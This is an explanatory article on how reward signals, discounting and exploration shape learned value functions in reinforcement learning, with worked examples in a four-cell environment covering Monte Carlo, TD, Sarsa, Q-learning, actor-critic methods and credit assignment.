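# How reward signals shape learned value functions through exploration in reinforcement learning

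## What are rewards, returns and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. In supervised learning, which is more common, a program instead learns from examples that come with the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and to train simulated gliders to climb on rising air.

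The reward is a number. A designer writes the rule that computes it, or trains another program to do so. Most reinforcement-learning programs choose actions using estimates of how much reward will follow from each situation, and they compute those estimates from whatever experience they collect. So a program's estimates and actions depend on its experience as well as on the reward rule.

### Agent, environment and reward

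The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, a description of the environment, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The policy is often probabilistic, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, write the resulting trajectory as S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. The reward for the first action is R₁ because it arrives with the next state, S₁. An episode is a trajectory that ends, such as one play of a game.

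The environment is modeled as a set of probabilities, p(s′, r | s, a), each giving the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. The reward computation also belongs to the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still struggle with the task, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

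A reward rule can be very short. For a robot that collects empty cans, Sutton and Barto use +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. They also state the reward hypothesis, a conjecture they credit to Michael Littman, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. They acknowledge that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions.

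Most of what follows uses an environment small enough to work out by hand. It has four cells in a row, and every episode starts in cell 1. The agent can move left or right, one cell at a time.

```
exit, pays 0.1  ←  [1] [2] [3] [4]  →  exit, pays 1
```

Moving left from cell 1 ends the episode with a reward of 0.1, and moving right from cell 4 ends it with a reward of 1. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The state is the cell number. It doesn't need to include the agent's earlier moves, because moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 however the agent got there.

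### From reward to return

A reward scores one step. What the agent has to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

In the row of cells, γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the right exit receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. An agent that leaves immediately by the left exit has a return of 0.1. If the agent steps right, steps back, and then walks to the right exit, it takes six moves and its return falls to 0.9⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.59.

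Discounting keeps returns finite in tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that collects +1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, which no better behaviour could exceed. With γ below 1 the sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so in cell 1 the left exit's 0.1 would beat a step to the right that gives no reward. At γ = 1 a delayed reward counts as much as an immediate one. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement. The likely reason is that a quick escape and a very slow one both have a return of exactly 1. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would give the quicker escape a higher return.

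Returns at neighbouring steps have a simple relation, and nearly all the theory rests on it:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The return can vary from one trajectory to another because the policy and the environment may both be random, so value functions average over that randomness. Vπ(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a regardless of what π would choose, and then follows π. The value of a terminal state is 0 because no rewards follow it.

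A state can have a high value even if reaching it brings no reward. A chess program that earns +1 only for winning receives 0 for reaching a position one move from checkmate, but the value of that position is close to 1. Similarly, the agent gets no reward for leaving cell 3 in either direction, but the cell has value because it is two moves from the big reward. Agents choose actions by value because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to a state with low value.

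The π in Vπ is the agent's policy, and the values depend on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) points out that in control theory "value function" means the best achievable value, whereas in reinforcement learning it applies to any policy. Here is how the values in the row of cells, to three decimals, differ between an agent that always moves right, one that tosses a fair coin at every step, and one that always moves left.

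| Policy | V, cell 1 | V, cell 2 | V, cell 3 | V, cell 4 | Q, left in cell 1 | Q, right in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.729 |
| Coin toss | 0.174 | 0.275 | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.100 | 0.247 |
| Always left | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

The last row shows that, for the agent that always moves left, a step right from cell 1 is worth 0.081, less than the 0.1 for leaving. After that step, the agent would turn round, walk back and collect the 0.1 two moves later than if it had left immediately, so the reward is discounted to 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081. The reward of 1 at the far end contributes nothing because the agent never gets there under this policy.

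The coin-toss values take a little more work, because the agent can wander back and forth many times. The relation between successive returns makes the calculation manageable. Taking the average of both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

The first sum runs over the actions, and the second runs over the possible next states and rewards. The value of a state is the average, over everything that could happen in the next step, of that step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For cell 2 under the coin toss, both moves give a reward of 0, so the value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.174 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.437 = 0.275, as in the table. Each state has one such equation, so the four cells give four linear equations in four unknowns, which have exactly one solution.

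Sutton and Barto's example, also with γ = 0.9, is a five-by-five grid where the agent moves in a random direction at each step and receives a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. Every move from cell A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Every move from cell B gives a reward of 5 and takes it to a cell nearer the middle. The value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because an agent at the bottom edge is likely to bump into it. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward, because the expected rewards from later reaching A or B outweigh the expected penalties for bumping into the edge.

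### The best achievable values

One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is at least as good as all the others, and such a policy is called optimal. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in a given state. There may be several optimal policies, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that they all share the same value function. The optimal values are written V* and Q*.

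They satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that mentions no policy. In place of the average over the agent's actions stands the maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV*(s′)]

Q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

In the row of cells it's easiest to work backwards from the large reward. In cell 4 a move to the right pays 1 and ends the episode, so the value of cell 4 is 1. A move right from cell 3 pays nothing and leads to a state worth 1, one step later, which makes cell 3 worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By the same step cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In cell 1 the agent has a real choice:

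Q*(1, left) = 0.1

Q*(1, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729

A cell's value is the larger of the two, so the optimal values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. This derivation assumed that moving left is never better in cells 2, 3 and 4. The assumption holds, because with these values a move left is worth 0.656 in cell 2, 0.729 in cell 3 and 0.81 in cell 4, in each case less than the move right. The values therefore solve the optimality equations, and since those equations have only one solution, no policy can achieve higher values.

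The same method raises the value of cell A in the five-by-five grid from 8.8 to 24.4. Under the best policy, the agent collects the reward of 10, walks the four cells back up to A, and repeats this five-step cycle forever. The discounted sum of these rewards is 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

An agent that knows the optimal action values, Q*, can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in its current state. It doesn't need to know where the action will lead. An agent that knows only the optimal state values, V*, has to look one step ahead, which requires knowing the probabilities of each possible next state and reward. In both cases the agent looks at most one step ahead, but its choice is the best in the long run because the optimal values already include expected future rewards.

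### The rule, the true values and the estimates

The values so far have been exact, computed with full knowledge of the environment. An agent usually doesn't know the environment's probabilities, and even when it does, computing exact values may take too long. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. An agent instead uses a learned value function, a set of estimates in a table or a neural network, which it revises as trajectories come in. Sutton and Barto use lowercase letters for true values and capitals for estimates in a table. Here, plain V(s) and Q(s, a) stand for the estimates, and Vπ, Qπ, V* and Q* for the true values.

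Reward rules, true values and estimated values are different things, but people describe them in much the same words. For example, the claim that the right exit is worth more than the left one is true of the reward rule, since the rewards are 1 and 0.1. For the true values in cell 1, the answer depends on the policy. Moving right is worth 0.729 and moving left 0.1 for an optimal agent, but the values are 0.081 and 0.1 for an agent that always moves left. The claim is false for a new agent's estimates, which are all 0.

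The designer writes the reward rule directly, chooses the discount factor and, if the environment is a simulation, builds that too. The designer can also set the initial value estimates, which learning then revises. The reward rule, discount factor, environment and policy together determine the true values, so the designer can change them only by changing at least one of those four. The designer has even less direct control over the learned estimates, because they also depend on which trajectories the agent has sampled.

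Suppose the designer of the row of cells raises the reward at the right exit from 1 to 2. The true optimal value of moving right from cell 1 immediately doubles to 1.458, but the new agent's estimate is still 0. Early trajectories that step right, turn back and leave by the left exit may raise the estimate a little, since such a detour has a return of 0.081. The edit itself doesn't affect the estimate until a trajectory reaches the right exit and the agent receives the 2.

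If an agent follows a fixed policy and averages the returns that follow each state, each average converges to that state's true value as the number of visits to the state grows without limit. Separate averages for each action taken in a state converge to the action values in the same way. A state that the agent never visits keeps its initial estimate, which is why an agent has to explore. Sutton and Barto suspect that even TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's expert-level backgammon program, may choose badly in a large fraction of the game's positions, namely those that never come up in play against experts.

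## How does one trajectory change the value function?

Nearly every revision of an agent's value estimates takes the same form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

The target is a number computed from experience, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. The step size α (alpha), usually between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the distance the estimate moves, so at α = 0.5 it moves halfway. A small α stops one lucky trajectory from changing the estimate much, but it also slows learning. The four update rules below differ only in their targets.

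### Monte Carlo and TD(0)

Monte Carlo methods use the return that actually followed the state:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, V(Sₜ) is the agent's estimate of that state's value, and Gₜ is the return from step t onward. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left.

Temporal-difference (TD) methods use the next reward and the agent's own estimate for the next state. The simplest of them is TD(0):

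V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(Sₜ₊₁) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just reached, or 0 if the episode is over. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, δₜ (delta). It is positive when the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, and negative when it turned out worse.

TD(0) uses the relation Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The agent has already seen Rₜ₊₁, and it replaces the unknown Gₜ₊₁ with its estimate V(Sₜ₊₁). Researchers call this bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to update another. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* points out that the Monte Carlo target requires the entire episode, while the TD target is available after one step.

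Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a drive home from work. The "reward" is the minutes each leg takes, without discounting, so the value of a state is the expected time left. The driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, then gets stuck behind a truck. Ten minutes later, still behind it, the driver expects another 10. The drive from the highway exit takes 23 minutes in all.

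With α = 0.5, Monte Carlo compares the 15 with the 23 and raises the estimate for the highway exit by 4 minutes, to 19. It can do this only once the driver is home. TD(0) compares the 15 with 10 + 10 = 20 and raises the estimate to 17.5 while the car is still behind the truck. The TD error at the highway exit is 5 minutes, and the remaining 3 minutes of the Monte Carlo error appear as the TD error of the next state, where the driver expected 10 minutes and needed 13. This holds generally. If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that step onward:

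Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

### One episode in the row of cells

Suppose that on its first trajectory in the row of four cells, the agent starts in cell 1, moves right four times and leaves by the right exit. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

| Cell | Reward for the move | Monte Carlo target | Monte Carlo estimate afterwards | TD(0) target | TD(0) estimate afterwards |
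|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.3645 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Monte Carlo changes all four estimates because every cell on the trajectory has a positive return. TD(0) changes only the estimate for cell 4, because only the last move produced a reward that the estimates had not predicted. When the agent moved from cell 1 to cell 2, it received no reward and the estimate for cell 2 was 0, so the target was 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the TD error was 0. The TD error was also 0 for the moves out of cells 2 and 3. Over later episodes, TD(0) can spread the value from cell 4 back to the earlier cells.

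Monte Carlo has the advantage here of learning something about every cell from one trajectory, but its targets depend on everything that happens later in the episode. The return from cell 1 would have been smaller if the agent had wandered before reaching the right exit, and smaller still if it had ended up at the left exit. Murphy's overview notes that Monte Carlo estimates have very high variance because a return adds up many random rewards along a random path. A TD target contains the randomness of only one step, but it also contains the error in the next state's estimate, which can be large early in training.

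An episode may also never end. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent crosses a grid against a crosswind and receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. Some policies keep the agent in the same place forever. A Monte Carlo agent following such a policy would never finish the episode, so it would never update its estimates or change its behaviour. A TD agent lowers its estimate of the useless action at each step until another action has a higher estimate.

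### Sarsa and Q-learning

TD(0) estimates the values of states. An agent that doesn't know where its actions lead needs estimates of action values, Q, to choose between them. Two standard rules apply the TD idea to actions. Sarsa uses

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

and Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, uses

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

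Aₜ is the action the agent took in state Sₜ, and Aₜ₊₁ is the action it takes next. The name Sarsa comes from the five items in the update: state, action, reward, state, action. In Q-learning, maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) is the largest estimate for any action available in the next state, whichever one the agent takes.

After the first trajectory in the row of cells, Q(4, right) is 0.5 and every other estimate is 0 under both Sarsa and Q-learning. Suppose that in the second episode, under both rules, the agent moves right from cell 3 to cell 4 and then tries a move left. Sarsa's target for the move out of cell 3 is 0.9 × Q(4, left) = 0, so Q(3, right) stays at 0. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × Q(4, right) = 0.45, so Q(3, right) rises to 0.225.

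A variant called Expected Sarsa averages over the actions the policy might take next. For an agent that chooses actions by coin toss, the target would be 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.225, and Q(3, right) would rise to 0.1125. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) treats all these rules as one TD update with different ways of estimating the next state's value.

Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the values of the policy that collects the data, including that policy's exploratory moves. Q-learning is off-policy, so it estimates the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. The two methods can therefore learn different routes. An off-policy method can also learn from old experience or human demonstrations, but AIhub's *RL without TD learning* (2025) argues that researchers have reasonably good recipes for scaling up on-policy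 learning and still lack an off-policy algorithm that scales to complex tasks with long horizons.

Q-learning with a table provably converges to the optimal action values, Q*, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps updating every state–action pair. Exploration still matters because the policy determines which table entries get updated, even though the max in the target removes the effect of the agent's next action on each update. Sarsa also converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every pair and its policy gradually becomes greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest estimate.

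### Two answers from the same data

With a table of values and a fixed policy, both Monte Carlo and TD(0) converge to the true values under suitable step sizes. Sutton and Barto compared their speed on a random walk with five states in a row, A to E. Every episode starts at C, and each step goes left or right with equal probability. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Without discounting, a state's value is the probability of leaving on the right from that state. Each value is the average of its two neighbours' values, counting the left exit as 0 and the right exit as 1, so the true values from A to E are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

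All the estimates started at 0.5. In the plotted run of TD(0), with α = 0.1, the first episode changed only the estimate for A, so the walk must have ended on the left. Every step before the last went between two states with an estimate of 0.5, so its TD error was 0. The last step changed A's estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. Monte Carlo would have lowered the estimate of every state on that walk, including C, whose estimate was already correct.

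Averaged over 100 runs, the TD estimates were consistently closer to the true values than the Monte Carlo estimates at the step sizes compared. With a constant step size, the TD estimates never settled completely because each new episode kept changing them.

Part of that difference might come from the choice of step sizes, so Sutton and Barto repeated the comparison with batch training to remove that effect. After each new episode, they ran all the episodes so far through the update rule repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. TD was still better. This is surprising at first, because batch Monte Carlo estimates each state's value as the average of the returns observed after it, which minimizes the squared error on those returns.

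Their eight-episode puzzle explains how TD can nevertheless be better. An observer knows nothing about a process with two states, A and B, except for these episodes, again without discounting:

- One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0.
- Six episodes start in B and end immediately with a reward of 1.
- One episode starts in B and ends immediately with a reward of 0.

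The process visited B eight times, and six of those visits produced a reward of 1, so both methods estimate B's value at 3/4. Batch Monte Carlo estimates A's value at 0 because the only return observed from A was 0. Batch TD uses the only observed transition from A, which gave a reward of 0 and led to B, so its estimate for A converges to 0 + 3/4 = 3/4.

Both answers are reasonable, Monte Carlo's because it fits the data perfectly (A was seen once, and no reward followed) and TD's because A has always led to B, which usually led to a reward. Batch TD gives the values that would be exactly right if the process had the transition probabilities and average rewards observed in the data. In Greydanus and Olah's terms, Monte Carlo averages over real trajectories, while TD also averages over paths made by joining trajectories where they meet. Joining the one real trajectory from A at B to each of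 the eight observed endings gives eight paths, six of which end in a reward of 1.

Which answer is better depends on whether B is the same state however the process got there. If it is, the process is Markov, and the TD answer should predict future episodes better. The single 0 after A is then weak evidence about A's value, since about a quarter of episodes that reach B end with 0 anyway. But if passing through A broke something that the description of B leaves out, so that every episode through A ended with 0, Monte Carlo would be right. TD's advantage in these examples comes from assuming that the state description is complete.

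In 2018 Sutton and Barto called it an open question whether temporal difference (TD) or Monte Carlo learning is faster, since no one had proved it either way. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) gives a partial answer for values stored in a table. It proves that, in the limit of large samples, TD's expected squared error in estimating a state's value is never larger than Monte Carlo's. TD's advantage can be much larger when estimating the difference in value between two states. In that case, TD's error grows with the time it takes trajectories from the two states to meet, while Monte Carlo's grows with the length of the whole task.

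### From a table to a neural network

Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so agents often estimate values with a function v(s, w), such as a neural network, where w is a list of adjustable numbers called weights. There are usually far fewer weights than states, so many states share the same weights, and updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

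The TD(0) update becomes

w ← w + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁, w) − v(Sₜ, w)] ∇v(Sₜ, w)

The bracketed term is the TD error again. The gradient, ∇v(Sₜ, w), gives the rate at which the estimate for Sₜ changes with each weight. If the TD error is positive, the update moves each weight in the direction that raises this estimate, and the weights with the most influence on it move furthest. Researchers call this a semi-gradient update because it treats the target as fixed, even though the target contains v(Sₜ₊₁, w) and so also changes with w. The Monte Carlo version uses the return Gₜ as the target and is a true gradient method, because Gₜ doesn't depend on the weights.

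The simplest way to share weights is to group states. Suppose the agent in the row of cells keeps one number for cells 1 and 2, and another for cells 3 and 4. On the same first trajectory of four moves right, the last step has a TD error of 1, which raises the second number to 0.5. Cell 4 now has an estimate of 0.5, as it did with the table. The agent has also generalised from cell 4 to cell 3, which now has the same estimate although the move out of it had a TD error of 0.

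The grouping also prevents the estimates from being exactly right. For an agent that always moves right, cell 3 is worth 0.9 and cell 4 is worth 1, and a single number can't equal both. Monte Carlo converges to the average, 0.95, while TD(0) converges to about 0.909. TD(0)'s updates in cell 4 move the shared number, x, towards 1, and its updates in cell 3 move x towards 0.9x. These updates balance when 1 − x = x − 0.9x. TD(0) is further off here because its target for cell 3 depends on x itself.

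Sutton and Barto found the same effect in a random walk with 1,000 states in 10 groups, where TD's final estimates were further from the true values than Monte Carlo's. For continuing tasks in which the estimate is a weighted sum of state features, TD's final mean squared error is provably at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable, or ten times at γ = 0.9. But TD often learns faster, so the better method depends partly on how long training lasts.

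For any differentiable function, a small update in state s changes the estimate for another state s′ by approximately

αδ ∇v(s, w) · ∇v(s′, w)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. With a table, two different states share no weights, so the sum is 0. For two states in the same group of cells, it is 1. With a neural network it may be any number, and it tends to be large and positive when both estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. The estimates for states that the network represents similarly then move together, whether or not those states lead to similar rewards.

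Greydanus and Olah show how this can go wrong in a grid with a long barrier, where the estimator blends the values of nearby cells. Cells on opposite sides of the barrier can be close in distance but many moves apart, so the estimator blends largely unrelated values. Both methods then make bad updates, and TD makes the problem much worse because it uses the wrong estimates as targets for other states. A neural network may also blend unrelated values early in training, but it can learn which states belong together.

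Researchers have measured how far updates spread in trained networks. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines interference as this product of two gradients. It finds that TD easily leads to weights with low interference that generalise too little, while supervised learning seems to have the opposite tendency. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) similarly reports that the updates of TD-trained value networks resemble those of a lookup table, and that updates to networks trained directly as policies have larger effects on other states. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates one possible cause, that having to fit highly variable targets early in training makes a network less likely to generalise smoothly. So a designer can't assume that a network will apply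 what it learns in one state to every state that a person would consider similar.

### How new values change the policy

In Sarsa and Q-learning, the policy is a by-product of the estimates, since the agent mostly picks the action with the highest one. An actor-critic method learns the policy separately. The actor is a policy π(a | s, θ) with its own weights, θ (theta). The critic is a learned value function, v(s, w), which judges the actor's choices. After each step the method computes the TD error, uses it to update the critic with the semi-gradient rule, and uses the same number to update the actor:

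θ ← θ + α_θ δₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The gradient is the direction that most increases the probability of the action the agent just took, and α_θ is the actor's step size. The update makes that action more likely in that state if the TD error is positive and less likely if it is negative. For discounted episodes, Sutton and Barto's full algorithm also multiplies the change by γᵗ, a factor omitted from the numbers below.

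In this example, the actor has one weight θ per cell and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). All the weights start at 0, so the agent is initially equally likely to move left or right. Both step sizes are 0.5, the critic is a table, and the first trajectory is again four moves right. The TD errors are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the actor changes only in cell 4. The gradient there is 0.5, so θ becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of moving right in cell 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.562.

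In the second episode the agent moves right from cell 3 to cell 4 and then left again, as in the Sarsa example. The move right has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the probability of moving right in cell 3 from 0.5 to 0.528 and the critic's estimate for cell 3 from 0 to 0.225. The move left then has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.5 ≈ −0.30, which lowers the probability of moving left in cell 4 from 0.438 to 0.417. Both moves have a reward of 0, so the TD errors have opposite signs only because of the critic's estimates.

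REINFORCE, a related method without a critic, uses the complete return in place of the TD error. After the first trajectory, it would have made moving right more likely in all four cells. Like other Monte Carlo methods, it can update only after the episode ends, and it tends to learn slowly because returns vary widely. Bootstrapping from a critic reduces the variance, but errors in the critic can bias the actor's updates.

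If the critic's estimates were exactly right for the current policy, the average TD error after taking action a in state s would equal the action's advantage, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the agent that tosses a coin, moving right from cell 1 has an advantage of about 0.07, so the actor learns to move right more often. For an agent that almost always moves left, the advantage is close to 0.081 − 0.1 = −0.019, so with an accurate critic, the actor would learn to move right even less often, although the reward and update rules are the same.

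New values change the policy, and the new policy visits different states and collects different rewards, which change the values again. The true values also change. As the coin-tossing agent learns to move right, the true value of cell 1 rises from 0.174 towards 0.729, and the critic has to track this change. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto et al.) describes value-based learning as a sequence of prediction problems, because each policy improvement changes both the distribution of states and their values.

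Agents without a separate actor are in the same loop, but their policies can change more abruptly. An actor's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, but when two action values are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can switch which action the agent prefers. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in deep Q-learning agents playing Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states, including in an agent whose batches had only 32 transitions. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. The finding is compatible with the evidence that TD-trained networks generalise weakly, because these switches can result from small changes in value. Algorithms that widened the gap between the best and second-best actions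 reduced the number of switches.

The churn stayed at a similar level when Schaul and colleagues trained the network on Monte Carlo returns, so bootstrapping was not the main cause. It dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. Much of the churn doesn't improve the policy. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had levelled off. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how such accidental changes accumulate in methods with separate value and policy networks. Training on one batch alters the value estimates for states outside it, the altered estimates affect the next policy update, and that update has side effects of its own.

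Schaul and colleagues also tested how the churn affects the data agents collect. They removed the random actions that normally provide exploration, and the agents still learned well in many games, apparently because their preferred actions changed so often that they kept trying different things. When the researchers also had the agent act from an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, its behaviour no longer followed each update and performance collapsed in most games.

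## How does credit for a reward reach earlier decisions?

By the time a reward arrives, the agent has usually made many decisions, some of which had nothing to do with the reward. The credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is to work out which decisions should have their values raised or lowered by the reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is difficult partly because the agent must distinguish outcomes caused by a decision from those due to luck.

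### One cell per episode

In the row of four cells, the first trajectory under TD(0) raised only the estimate for cell 4. Suppose the agent moves right four times in every episode, again with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| After episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
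| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In episode 2, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 still has a reward of 0, but cell 4 now has an estimate of 0.5. The target for cell 3 is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 0.225. In episode 3, the target for cell 2 is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and its estimate rises to 0.101. The estimate for cell 1 first rises in episode 4, to 0.046.

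The reward's effect moves back only one cell per episode because the agent updates each cell before it has updated the next one. When the agent leaves cell 2 in episode 2, the estimate for cell 3 is still 0. An agent that stored the first episode and updated the cells in reverse order would get estimates of 0.5, 0.225, 0.101 and 0.046 from that episode alone.

The credit is also very small at first. The value of a state that is d moves from the reward first changes in episode d, by αᵈγᵈ⁻¹. With the same settings and a reward 20 moves away, the first change to the starting state's value would be about 0.0000001. Later episodes increase the value, as the table shows for cell 1. Monte Carlo is much faster on this trajectory, and its estimate for cell 1 would be 0.683 after four episodes.

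### Looking several steps ahead

There are many possible targets between the single reward that TD(0) uses and the complete return that Monte Carlo uses. The n-step return adds up the next n rewards and then uses the estimate for the state reached after them:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The update moves V(Sₜ) towards this target by the fraction α, as before. If the episode ends within n steps, the target is the complete return. With n = 1 the method is TD(0), and with n at least as long as the episode it is Monte Carlo. In the row of cells, a two-step method changes cells 3 and 4 in the first episode, and credit reaches cell 1 in the second episode instead of the fourth. The drawback is that the agent can't update a state until n steps after visiting it.

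Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* compares one-step and 10-step Sarsa in a grid where all action-value estimates start at 0 and the only reward is at the goal. After one episode, in which the agent reaches the goal by a long, winding path, one-step Sarsa has raised the value of only the last action, while 10-step Sarsa has raised the values of the last 10.

Intermediate values of n did best when Sutton and Barto tested values from 1 to 512 on a random walk with 19 states, which gives a reward of −1 for leaving on the left and +1 for leaving on the right. For each n, they tried a range of step sizes and measured the error in the estimates over the first 10 episodes, averaged over 100 repetitions.

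In the walk, information from the two exits moves inward slowly when n is small. When n is very large, almost every target is a complete return of either −1 or +1, while the true values run from −0.9 to 0.9. The agent then needs many episodes to average out the randomness.

Researchers call this a trade-off between variance, the scatter in complete returns, and bias, the average error in a target that comes from the agent's own estimates. When the coin-tossing agent starts from cell 1 in the row of four cells, half of its episodes have a return of 0.1, and one in 16 has a return of 0.729. A one-step target varies less, but if the estimate for cell 2 is still 0, the target for moving right from cell 1 is always 0, although that move is worth 0.247.

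A longer return reduces the bias because it multiplies the estimate at its end by γⁿ. Sutton and Barto show that the largest error in the average n-step return, over all states, is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the current estimates. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 0.9 for one step and about 0.35 for ten.

Longer returns cause another problem for off-policy learning, because they include the results of the agent's later exploratory actions. Suppose an agent chooses each move by tossing a coin but is learning the values of always moving right. If it moves right from cell 1 and later leaves through the left exit, the low return is not evidence against the first move, because the policy being evaluated would never have moved left.

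The standard correction weights each return by how much more likely the evaluated policy was to take the later actions than the policy that generated the data. The evaluated policy moves right with probability 1 and the data-generating policy with probability 0.5, so each later move right doubles the weight and a single move left makes it 0. A straight walk from cell 1 gets a weight of 8 and most other trajectories get 0, so the correction adds a lot of variance. Tree backup avoids these weights by using the agent's current estimates for the actions it didn't take.

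### Traces and generalised advantage estimation

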